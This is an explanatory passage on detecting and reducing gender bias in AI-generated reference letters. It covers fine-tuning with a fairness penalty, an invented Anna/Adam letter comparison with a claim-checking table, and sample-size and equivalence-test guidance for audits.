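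Developers can try to remove the association itself through fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The simplest version would use each letter twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, so that the name gives the model no help in predicting the praise. A more direct version would add a penalty for unequal wording to the quantity that training minimizes:

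loss = (prediction error on good letters) + λ × (men's average agency score − women's average agency score)²

The developer chooses λ, the weight given to the difference in the loss. If λ is too small, the difference remains. If it is too large, the model can reduce the loss by writing the same vague letter for everybody.

The closest experimental evidence for the principle is the pronoun-swapping experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues, but it did not test how a model describes people.

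Post-training meant to reduce bias can also overcorrect. Researchers quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* warn against treating a model's preference for women and people of color as a "fairness fix", because it may be such an overcorrection.

A penalty on one measure of bias does not constrain the others. A model trained to write equal numbers of agentic sentences about men and women could still call men gifted and women diligent. Its developer would have to test ability words, hedges and omitted facts separately, and repeat the tests after each update.

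### Checking one pair of letters

An invented example shows how a user can check a single letter. A manager at a clinic needs a reference for Anna Clark. The manager has noted that Anna led a team of four that rebuilt the booking system, that the average wait fell from 30 days to 21, and that she trained two new colleagues.

The manager requests one letter for Anna and another, from the same notes, for an imaginary Adam Clark. The relevant parts are:

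- **Anna:** "Anna helped rebuild our booking system, which cut the average wait from 30 days to 21. She patiently trained two new colleagues and is a joy to work with."
- **Adam:** "Adam led the team of four that rebuilt our booking system and cut the average wait from 30 days to 21. He is a natural leader with a brilliant analytical mind."

Next, the manager lists every claim in either letter and compares it with the notes.

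| Claim | In the notes? | Anna's letter | Adam's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led the team of four | Yes | Weakened to "helped" | Yes |
| Average wait fell from 30 days to 21 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained two new colleagues | Yes | Yes | Missing |
| Was patient | No | Yes | No |
| Is a joy to work with | No | Yes | No |
| Is a natural leader | No | No | Yes |
| Has a brilliant analytical mind | No | No | Yes |

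Removing the unsupported praise deletes the last four claims, but Anna's letter still understates her role. The manager also has to change "helped rebuild" to "led the team of four that rebuilt". If the manager knows that Anna was patient, that claim can go back in, preferably with an example.

The corrected letter for Adam would contain the same three facts. After a final swap of the names and pronouns, both letters should be equally true of a person with this record.

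This check improves Anna's letter, but one pair of letters can't show that the model is biased. Generating a second letter for each name gives a rough idea of how much the letters vary when the name stays the same.

### Repeating the check over a sample

To test a remedy properly, an auditor uses many sets of notes and generates four letters from each: one for a man and one for a woman, with and without the remedy. The quantity of interest is the change in the gap:

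change = (men's average − women's average with the remedy) − (men's average − women's average without it)

If the original gap is 0.27 standard deviations and a remedy halves it, an 80% chance of detecting the change would require about 1,700 independent letters per gender in each condition. If the same notes are reused for both genders and both conditions, and the four scores for each set of notes have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, about 860 sets would be enough.

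A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the gap is gone. The auditor should decide in advance how large a gap is tolerable, such as 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, and check that the whole 95% confidence interval lies within that range. With 800 independent letters per gender, the interval extends 0.098 standard deviations on each side of the estimate, so even with a sample this large, the result would pass only if the estimated gap were almost exactly zero.

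The auditor should also report the men's and women's averages separately, to show whether the gap closed because women now get credit for their work or because men lost credit for theirs. Only the first is an improvement, since the second leaves both groups with inaccurate letters.

Checking a letter's accuracy requires comparing it with the notes in both directions. The natural language inference model that Wan and colleagues used can flag sentences in the letter that the notes don't support. Using it to check whether the letter supports each fact in the notes finds omissions, such as the training missing from Adam's letter. People should review a sample of the flagged sentences because some will be harmless stock phrases.

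A remedy can pass every test of equal wording and still make the letters blander. To check for this, the auditor can hide the names and ask readers to match each letter to the notes it came from. With five sets of notes to choose from, guessing gives 20% accuracy. If readers match 80% of the original letters but only 45% of those written with the remedy, the letters have lost details that distinguish one applicant from another.

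Measuring differences by race requires a larger sample, because the auditor must compare men with women within each racial group and then compare the groups. The earlier figure of about 215 independent letters per gender applies within each group, so four groups require about 1,720 letters. An overall average from the same number of letters would be more precise, but it would not have shown what happened to the reviews of Black women.
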